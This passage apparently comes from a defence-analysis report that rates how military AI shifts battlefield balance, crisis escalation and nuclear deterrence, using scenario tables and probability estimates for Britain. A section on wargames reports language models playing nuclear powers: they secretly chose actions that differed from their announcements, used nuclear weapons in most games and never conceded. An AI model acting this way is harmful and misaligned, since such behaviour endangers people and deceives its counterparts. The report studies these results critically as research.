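*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) notes that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are changing how the war in Ukraine is fought. Their effect on the balance between attack and defence is different for taking ground than for bombing cities.

Advancing on the ground has become harder. In another study, RAND researchers conclude from the war that future attackers will struggle where they can't control the air. Persistent surveillance exposes their troops, jamming and strikes disrupt their command, and long-range weapons hit them as they advance. *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026) also says that the spread of sensors is making concealment harder.

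This supports the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which the defender covers the whole front. It counts against a strong version of the RAND team's claim about hiding, at least for now. But *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, finds that uncrewed systems, AI and commercial sensors create opportunities for deception as well as problems, so armies might still learn to hide from the new sensors.

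It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to the difficulty of attacking. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024), which describes a visit to Ukraine earlier that year, reports that most drones there still had a remote pilot. These drones are useless without a radio link to the pilot, so both sides invested in jamming. Jamming is less effective against Russia's newer self-guiding drones. The advantage could therefore change again before 2031, and the RAND researchers who studied the war also warn that such balances can change quickly.

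The condition about control of the air limits what Britain can learn from Ukraine. NATO's air forces are much stronger than Ukraine's. If they controlled the air over the Baltic states, a Russian advance would be even harder, and NATO could retake lost ground more easily.

A defender has to protect many cities, ports and power stations, while an attacker can choose which to strike. Interception rates are a useful measure here because they determine how many drones the attacker has to launch for each one that arrives. Ukraine shoots down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, so Russia has to launch about 2.2 for each one that arrives. At an interception rate of 90% it would have to launch ten, and at 95% twenty. An increase of a few percentage points therefore raises the attacker's costs far more when the rate is already high.

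Defenders are using AI as well. NATO demonstrated Merops, an AI-powered system for shooting down drones, in a live-fire exercise in Poland in November 2025. To judge its effect on the balance, the analysts would need its success rate against autonomous drones and the full cost of each interception, including misses. They should also count the value of what the interceptors save, because firing a $1 million missile at a $50,000 drone is worthwhile if the drone was about to hit a $100 million aircraft.

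### Finding and repairing software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four of them in Windows. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds some at random:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
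| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and the defender each find ten flaws, only about one of the attacker's ten is also on the defender's list. As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker gains until each side finds half of them. After that, further improvement favours the defender.

In 2019, people could still consistently find flaws that automated tools missed. AI models now find serious flaws in widely used software, so attackers and defenders can both find more flaws than before. Nobody can say what share of flaws they can find, because the total number is unknown and programmers keep adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would clearly gain in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

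The overlap between the two lists matters as much as their length. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender more than the table suggests.

The model also assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw, and AI can help them exploit it before everyone has updated. A cloud company may install a repair within hours, but it may take months to reach a warship at sea or an old controller in a water plant. AI could therefore favour the defence in modern, well-run systems while making neglected ones easier to attack, and Britain's armed forces depend on both.

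The best evidence for this row would be how long it takes to fix a flaw on most machines after it is discovered, compared with how long attackers need to exploit it. A count of the flaws AI finds can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

### What governments believe

The actual balance between attack and defence affects who would win a war and what losses each side would suffer, while leaders' perception of it affects what they buy, how they deploy their forces and whether they expect to gain from war. The perceived balance can differ from the actual one for years, because only a war between the states concerned fully tests it.

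The best-known examples of misjudging this balance come from the world wars. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick, easy victories and thought the next war would also favour the attacker, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argued that if the leaders had known how strong defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. Britain and France later made the opposite mistake. They expected defence to dominate again, so they felt safe with a relaxed military posture and did not attack in the west while Germany was busy in Poland.

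AI makes such mistakes more likely because rivals can't easily count or inspect software. A Russian general might watch the American campaign in Iran and conclude that AI makes attack easy, although the result depended heavily on air power that Russia doesn't have. The two entries therefore need different evidence. The analysts can rate the actual balance using loss rates, interception rates and exercises, and the perceived balance using budgets, military doctrine and what officers write for one another.

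### The ratings for the British example

The analysts split this row into five scenarios.

| Scenario | National impact | International impact | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground war, gain:** For each pound NATO spends on defending a Baltic town, Russia would have to spend at least 50% more than in 2026 to take it | Severe | Severe | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Low |
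| **Long-range strikes, loss:** For each pound Britain spends on protecting its ports and air bases, Russia could do the same damage at half the 2026 cost | Severe | Significant | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |
| **Cyber, loss:** A hostile state uses flaws found by AI to disrupt an essential British service for more than a week | Significant | Significant | Likely (55–75%) | Low |
| **Cyber, gain:** AI lets British defenders repair most serious flaws in key military systems before attackers can use them | Significant | Significant | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |
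| **Perceived balance, loss:** Russia and NATO both conclude that AI favours attack, and move much of their new spending to strike forces | Significant | Significant | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Low |

The defenders' gain on the ground is a realistic possibility because sensors and drones already make it difficult to advance in Ukraine, and AI should let fewer soldiers cover more of a front. It isn't rated higher because autonomous drones could also help Russia destroy the defenders' drones and guns. This gain and the earlier scenario, in which Russian drones overwhelm the Baltic defences, are unlikely to both happen. Their likelihoods are consistent because they add up to less than 100%, but analysts who change one should also change the other.

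The loss from long-range strikes is less likely because interceptors are improving along with drones, and halving the attacker's cost in five years would be a large change. Attackers in the cyber scenarios need to find only one neglected system, while defenders would have to replace or update many old ones by 2031. Both cyber impacts are rated "significant" because Britain could repair the damage within a few years.

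Confidence in all the ratings is low, but for different reasons. On the ground, published data still don't isolate AI's contribution. In cyberspace, governments keep many attacks and security flaws secret. For the perceived balance, military budgets don't show why governments buy what they do. Trials of autonomous drones against NATO's own defences would do most to improve the first two ratings.

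## Rating the risk of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. A strong defence may keep Russia from winning a war in the Baltic, but a dispute there could still escalate. The escalation row covers whether AI makes a crisis more likely to become a war, or a small war more likely to become a large one.

SIPRI's 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act, and inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not expect its rival to see the act as crossing a threshold. Rating each kind requires different evidence. Tests on a range can expose software faults that could cause accidental escalation, but they cannot show how a foreign government would interpret an intentional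 strike.

### How AI could make a crisis worse

The most familiar worry is that leaders will have less time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 12 minutes to reach a British air base, and staff need seven minutes to detect it, identify it and brief a minister, which leaves the minister five minutes to decide. If software cuts the staff work to three minutes, the minister has nine. But if Russia then buys a missile that arrives in six minutes, the minister has only three. AI can therefore increase or reduce the time leaders have, and analysts can find out which by timing the same steps in successive exercises.

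Fear of losing forces can also make a government act early, like the Russian leaders in the earlier example who expect strikes on their headquarters. Signs of this fear would include Russian units dispersing earlier in exercises, or local commanders receiving more authority to fire. (The same fear about nuclear forces belongs in the row on nuclear deterrence.)

Governments may also misread how much of a rival's behaviour is automated. If a Russian patrol boat fires on a British drone, the British government has to guess whether an officer gave the order or software reacted to the drone's sudden turn. A government might automate its forces to show that it will not back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. But the rival can't see a software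 setting, so it may miss the warning.

Accidents become more dangerous when automated systems react to each other. For example, one drone might turn to avoid a collision, another might classify the turn as an attack, and both might call for support before an officer has looked at the screen. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports fears of such "flash wars". Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, warn that automated self-defence could in effect let a machine start a war. Engineers can test how British systems react to one another but not how they react to Russian software, because they have no copy of it.

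A deepfake of a general ordering an attack would mislead a government directly only if officials believed it and acted before checking with their own sources. It might more easily mislead the public, who could then demand retaliation from ministers who know the video is false. The existence of deepfakes also makes it easier to dismiss a genuine message, such as a recorded apology for an accident. In each case, the analysts can compare how long verification takes with how long the government has to respond.

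Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system gave no alert. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew after the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile. Erskine and Miller add that language models may increase this deference, because people tend to assume there is judgement behind fluent, human-sounding text.

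Finally, leaders may be more willing to use force if they expect few casualties among their own troops. A minister who would refuse to send pilots over defended territory might agree to send drones, and each extra mission creates another chance of an incident. The best way to check for this effect is to compare how often governments approve crewed and uncrewed missions over the same area. However, much of the effect comes from removing the crew, which remotely piloted drones do without AI.

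### How AI could calm a crisis

Better surveillance can show that an attack is not coming. If software confirms from satellite images that Russian units are returning to barracks after an exercise, NATO has less reason to put its own forces on alert. But the same surveillance also shows where those units are, which may make Russian commanders more afraid of a surprise attack.

Faster analysis can also give governments more time to think, if they use the time saved that way. Staff could ask a decision-support system to suggest innocent explanations for an incident, or to predict how Moscow would see their reply. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI, so staff might also get better at recognising the system's mistakes.

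Uncrewed systems can also reduce the risk of escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Had the aircraft carried a crew, he would have faced much more pressure to strike. The absence of a crew can therefore make leaders less likely to retaliate when an aircraft is shot down, although it can also make them more willing to send one.

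### Wargames with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame about a conventional crisis in which both people and machines made decisions. The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which supports the concern that signals could be misread. The report concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably understand signals less well than people, especially attempts to de-escalate.

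RAND calls this work exploratory. A single game can reveal behaviour that nobody had predicted, such as the use of autonomy settings as signals, but like other wargames it can't show how often that behaviour would occur. The designers also decide the speed and behaviour of the imaginary machines, so the result partly reflects their assumptions.

A larger experiment allows some comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with Chinese boats near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the scenario, the weapon then misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams recommended a response.

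The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's attitude. Only China's attitude had a significant effect on the experts' choices. This suggests that after an AI accident, a government's view of its rival's intentions may matter more than the technical details. Teams told that the weapon was inaccurate did not set significantly different rules for its use, which is also worrying. But with 48 teams spread over several versions of the game, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

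### Do officers trust the machine too much?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. The comparison group had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a sample of 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

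Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide:

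| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted share of trials in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjustment accounts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested, which suggests they paid attention to its quality.

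This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, and AI tools had become far more common by then. They were also students doing a short online exercise for a little course credit, not tired officers in a command post. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

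Even the cadets' rate of 8% would matter in a long campaign. If software gave 50 wrong recommendations, staff would follow four of them. Better software would make fewer errors, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people are more likely to miss the errors of a system that is nearly always right.

The last line of the table is easy to overlook. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Training officers only to distrust AI could therefore cause some of the accidents such training is meant to prevent.

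### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the parts of governments. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). Eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and found early escalation in every combination, with no predictable pattern.

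*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The study tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that researchers should look at the worst runs as well as the average.

Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate tournament in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led imaginary nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the affected player that it was an accident.

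At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. No model ever made a concession, although the options ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a simulated accident turned into all-out war. These two cases illustrate how accidents become more dangerous as a crisis intensifies, because fewer steps remain before the worst one.

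*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger test, gave a different impression. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording. Eight models answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

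Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games, each with about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, independently each time, 47% of such games would include a nuclear strike. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's players were trying to win a contest, and in some scenarios losing meant the end of their regime, whereas the models in the benchmark only had to recommend one step.

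The models' answers to the benchmark also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* also describes an earlier benchmark, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The two tests used different models and questions, so neither result reliably supports a general claim about bias.

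The language in which a model writes its analysis can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. An instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93%, and an instruction to write it all in Japanese produced 37%. Four other models launched at least 83% of the time in every language and scenario. Each figure comes from 30 runs of a prompt that presented the decision as a board game and didn't mention civilians.

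### Comparing models with people

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their Taiwan game to three GPT models. The oldest, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models were no closer to human behaviour. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, although such traits would surely matter in a real team.

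*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with graduate students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Some escalation in model simulations may therefore come from the exercise itself, and a study without human players can't measure how much.

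All these simulations differ greatly from how armed forces use AI. No government has put a language model in charge of a crisis. Staff use such models to search reports, summarise intelligence and draft options, usually with other software and under instructions that researchers outside the armed forces don't know. Whether a model launches missiles in a game may not predict whether it will leave a crucial fact out of a summary. Companies also replace their models every few months, so results for one model may not apply to the next.

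The simulations are most useful for finding conditions that make advice worse, such as deadlines. The Ministry of Defence could then test its own system under those conditions, with officers reading the output. The analysts shouldn't copy the 95% or the 2% into their matrix, because neither is an estimate of what a government would do.

### What real crises add

Real incidents involve the people who would make the decisions in a crisis, and they have real consequences, but they are few and differ from one another in many ways. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Neither incident led to an exchange of fire between Russian forces and American or NATO forces. The United States also did not bomb Iran after Iran shot down an American drone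 in 2019.

These cases suggest that governments can treat the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a crew. But three cases are too few to show that an exchange of fire is unlikely. Even if the true chance of one were 50% per incident, there would be about a 12% chance that all three incidents passed without one. People also controlled or programmed these aircraft in fairly traditional ways, so the incidents are little evidence of how governments would react to a machine that chose its own target.

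In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. Two nuclear-armed states can therefore use many drones against each other and still stop fighting. But fear of nuclear war and pressure from other governments may explain the ceasefire better than the weapons do.

The 2026 war on Iran was a deliberate escalation. Maven made the campaign easier to run, but that is not evidence that AI influenced the decision to start it. Leaders could still have found that decision easier if they expected a fast and effective campaign. Records of what they were told about likely losses would help settle the question, but governments rarely release them so soon.

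In March 2022, the best-known wartime deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender. He quickly denied it, and they fought on. The case is only partly reassuring, because the forgery was crude and its audience had good reason to doubt it. A convincing recording of a private military order, released a few minutes before a decision, would be harder to counter.

Payne raises a more general problem with the historical record. In the about 80 years that nuclear weapons have existed, no crisis between great powers has ended in their use. This may be because leaders are strongly restrained, or because they have been lucky.

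### From evidence to a rating

To turn the evidence into a rating, the analysts begin with one specific scenario, in which an act caused by military AI leads NATO and Russian forces to exchange fire by the end of 2031. They then estimate how likely each step is, assuming the previous one has happened.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia have a serious military crisis | 60% | 70% | 80% |
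| AI causes a dangerous act that would not otherwise have happened | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| The two sides exchange fire as a result | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **All three steps** | **6%** | **13%** | **22%** |

The estimates are judgements, each based on its own evidence. The incursion into Poland supports a high figure for the first step. RAND's game and the cadet experiment show that the second step is plausible, and the number of automated systems near the border will probably grow. The third figure is lower because governments have usually shown restraint after losing a drone. The simulations with language models do not change any of the figures, because officers and ministers will decide whether to return fire.

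Lowering all three central estimates by ten percentage points cuts the result from 13% to 6%, and raising them by ten points increases it to 22%. This sensitivity is a good reason to report a range and to have several people make the estimates. For a 2024 pilot study, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton wrote detailed scenarios of crises in 2029 between the United States and China, North Korea or Russia, along with explicit assumptions about each country's forces and policies. The analysts in London could give similar material to officers, Russia specialists and experienced forecasters, collect their estimates separately, and then ask those who disagree most which step they see differently.

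Several mechanisms can contribute to the same event, so adding up their risks would count some events more than once. For example, a false report, a short deadline and an officer who trusts the software too much might together cause one strike.

### The ratings for the British example

| Scenario | National impact | International impact | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited clash, loss:** An act caused by military AI leads NATO and Russian forces to exchange fire, but the fighting stops within days | Significant | Significant | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Low |
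| **Major war, loss:** A crisis becomes a major conventional war between NATO and Russia, and would not have done so without AI | Severe | Severe | Remote chance (1–5%) | Low |
| **Easier use of force, loss:** Britain joins a military operation that it would have refused without AI, because ministers expect few British casualties | Significant | Significant | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |
| **Restraint, gain:** AI analysis shows in time that an apparent Russian attack is an accident or a forgery, and NATO holds back a strike | Significant | Significant | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Low |

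The likelihood of a limited clash is based on the central estimate of 13%. If one clash in ten grew into a major war, the chance of a major war starting this way would be about 1%. Fear of losing forces, or bad advice to leaders, could also turn a crisis into a major war without a limited clash first, so the analysts put the total likelihood of a major war at about 2%. Nuclear use is rated in a separate row.

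The third scenario is more likely because it doesn't require an accident or a Russian mistake. British ministers would only have to be slightly more willing to use force, once in five years, anywhere in the world. Its rating is no higher because many other things affect such decisions, and because ministers might make the same choice with ordinary drones.

The gain requires a serious crisis (70%), an ambiguous event that makes NATO consider a strike (50%), and AI analysis that changes the decision (40%), for a combined probability of 14%. Such a gain may be more common than the record will show, because governments seldom announce when they decide against a strike.

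Confidence in all these ratings is low because no experiment has yet tested serving commanders using their actual software in a realistic crisis. A series of NATO exercises could do this by giving AI support to some teams but not others, and planting the same false report with every team. Comparing the teams would show whether the software helped staff catch the error or led them to act on it sooner.

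## Rating effects on nuclear deterrence

The escalation row stops short of nuclear use, which needs its own row because it is deterred in a different way. A nuclear-armed state deters attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The threat to retaliate would be empty if an attacker could destroy all of the state's nuclear weapons in a single strike, but attacking would be suicidal if enough of them would survive to destroy the attacker's cities.

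This ability also affects how the defender behaves. A government that trusts its weapons to survive can wait to find out what is happening, while one that fears losing them may fire at the first warning. Its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. AI therefore matters to deterrence if it changes whether the weapons would survive, whether governments believe they would, or how reliably leaders can tell that an attack is under way.

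### Three routes from AI to deterrence

The analysts in London can separate three ways in which AI could have these effects:

- **Nuclear command:** Software helps to authorise or transmit a launch order, or steers a vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon.
- **Information for the decision:** Software helps staff to detect an attack, analyse intelligence or plan a response.
- **Conventional forces:** AI helps drones, missiles, submarines or hackers to find or hit an opponent's nuclear weapons, or the radars and radio links that serve them.

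Early warning usually counts as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The analysts treat it separately because a faulty warning misleads a leader, while a faulty command system could bypass the leader.

SIPRI's 2025 paper focuses on how AI in conventional forces could affect nuclear deterrence, because nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyberattack on a shared satellite could therefore be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war.

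### How many weapons have to survive

Suppose an attacker tries to destroy all 60 of a country's mobile missile launchers at once. The table shows the result if each launcher's fate is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | Less than 0.001% |
| 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 3 | 5% |
| 98% | 1.2 | 30% |
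| 99% | 0.6 | 55% |

The last column is the chance of destroying one launcher, raised to the 60th power. If that chance is 90%, the attacker would almost certainly face retaliation, but at 98% the attacker would have a 30% chance of escaping retaliation. An improvement of eight percentage points therefore makes complete success more than 150 times as likely.

Raising the share of launchers destroyed from 90% to 98% is hard. The attacker has to find each launcher, reach it before it moves, and destroy it. If these steps succeed 97%, 97% and 96% of the time, the attacker destroys 90% of the launchers. Destroying 98% requires each step to succeed about 99.3% of the time. AI could help most with finding launchers and reaching them before they move.

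Missile defence would make the attacker's task easier. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and defences stopped half of those missiles, the chance that none got through would rise from 0.2% to about 5% in the 90% case.

The launchers' fates are unlikely to be independent, however. Suppose the attacker tracks all of them with one algorithm, which is equally likely to succeed or fail at distinguishing the launchers from the defender's decoys. Each launcher has a 98% chance of being destroyed if the algorithm succeeds and an 82% chance if it fails. The average is still 90%, so six launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.2% to about 15%. A large number of survivors also becomes more likely, because nearly 11 launchers survive on average when the decoys work.

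The defender should therefore worry about anything its launchers have in common, such as a radio signal or the tunnels they usually hide in. The attacker can't tell in advance which of the two cases it will face, and an 85% chance of nuclear retaliation would deter almost any government. But the defender's leaders may find a 15% chance of being disarmed intolerable and put their forces on higher alert. AI could make a crisis more dangerous long before it made a first strike attractive.

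Britain's force is much more concentrated. It has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea at all times. With only one on patrol, the chance of Britain losing its second-strike capability is roughly the chance that Russia can find and sink that boat. If each boat had an independent 5% risk of being sunk, putting a second one to sea would reduce the risk of losing both to 0.25%. A second boat would help much less if Russia had learned to recognise the sound of the whole class.

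### Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

An article in Asia Times predicts that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the 20th century. AI would combine signals from ships, aircraft and drone boats to locate submarines in real time, and fibre-optic cables on the seabed would also serve as microphones. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, raises a similar concern about sensors in chokepoints such as the GIUK gap, the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. On land, drones might follow mobile launchers continuously.

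At the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific this summer, the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar for targeting submarines, according to Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) adds that the system can be retrained rapidly, which should help it cope with unfamiliar submarines or waters. To judge its strategic effect, the analysts would need to know how often it finds a submarine that is trying to hide, and how often it mistakes something else for one.

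The opposing case starts with the difficulty of communicating with underwater drones. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so the drones have to rely mainly on sound, which carries little data and can give away their position. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) that this limits "how far, how fast, and how much" an operator can communicate with a distant drone. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), which Jones wrote with David Victor, finds that the seas are still far from transparent. In *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary, they conclude that stealth rather than connectivity will decide who has the advantage under water.

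The slow development of large underwater drones supports their caution. O'Connor reports that the US Navy's Orca is about five years late and that the Manta Ray, another American design, should be ready for operations in about a decade.

Horowitz notes that British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, which makes them easier to look for than submarines that can go straight from port into deep water. But he thinks watching even these chokepoints would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. On land, he argues, an attacker has to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them all before they move. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres per hour can be 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes.

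Navies trying to hide their submarines can also use AI. Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* describes the US Navy's interest in using it to design a stealthier attack submarine, although the navy does not expect to buy the first one before 2040. According to Shephard's *Unsettled waters in the North*, changes in the Arctic are also making submarines harder to detect, which is increasing demand for new sensors.

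The evidence suggests that submarines in the open ocean will stay hidden through 2031. A transparent ocean would require several technologies to mature together, and the most visible programmes are running late. The argument from physics is weaker near chokepoints and coasts, where distances are short and cables can connect the sensors, and it does not apply to weapons on land. SIPRI expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, and large, varied arsenals to remain relatively secure. It considers smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more exposed.

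Aircraft at fixed bases are the easiest nuclear forces to target. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones several times against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to part of a nuclear force doesn't automatically lead to a nuclear response. But Russia also has missiles in silos and submarines, and Ukraine could not have followed up with a disarming strike. Russia might see a similar attack by NATO as the start of one.

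### Warnings and false alarms

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled an incoming American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Such scepticism is usually right because real attacks are so rare that even an accurate system's warnings are likely to be mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 1 in every 100,000 events a warning system assesses is a real attack. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of other events. In 10 million assessments, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 warning in 100 would be real.

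The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects 99.9% of attacks | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% of cases | 9% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor with the same error rates confirms the warning | 91% |
| The second sensor confirms it but repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2% |

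Nearly all the errors are false alarms, so AI would do much more good by reducing those than by improving detection, which would hardly help. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as comparing the heat of a suspected launch with the recorded signatures of known missiles, or looking for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile.

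The last two rows show the danger of combining sensors carelessly. A satellite and a radar that fail for different reasons provide a strong check on each other. But if one AI model interprets data from both, a single flaw in the model can produce the same error in each interpretation, and the officer will mistake them for two independent confirmations.

False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, when a warning is as likely to be right as wrong and leaders have good reason to take it seriously. The warning system can estimate whether an object is a missile, but someone still has to judge how likely an attack is at that moment. SIPRI describes AI as good at solving puzzles, such as where a missile will land, but poor at resolving mysteries, such as what a rival government intends.

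Such a system is hard to test. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because hardly any real data on nuclear attacks exists. They can measure false alarms on the many harmless rocket launches and sensor faults that occur in peacetime, but they have too few real attacks to check the 99% detection rate. A government that relied on the software might also employ fewer watch officers, or its officers might defer to it, and then there might be no one to question a false alarm as Petrov did.

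The consequences of a false alarm depend on how quickly a state plans to fire. According to SIPRI, the United States and Russia keep weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning. France does not launch on warning, and China and India usually store their warheads apart from their launchers. Britain can also wait, as long as its submarine on patrol is safe. The main danger to Britain from a false alarm is therefore a mistaken launch by Russia or the United States.

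False alarms make submarines hard to find, even with accurate detection software. Suppose a submarine is in one of 10,000 squares of ocean, and software searches all of them with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It will probably flag the submarine's square, along with about 100 empty ones that look just as suspicious. An attacker would have to check them all while the submarine kept moving.

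### Horowitz's argument about confidence

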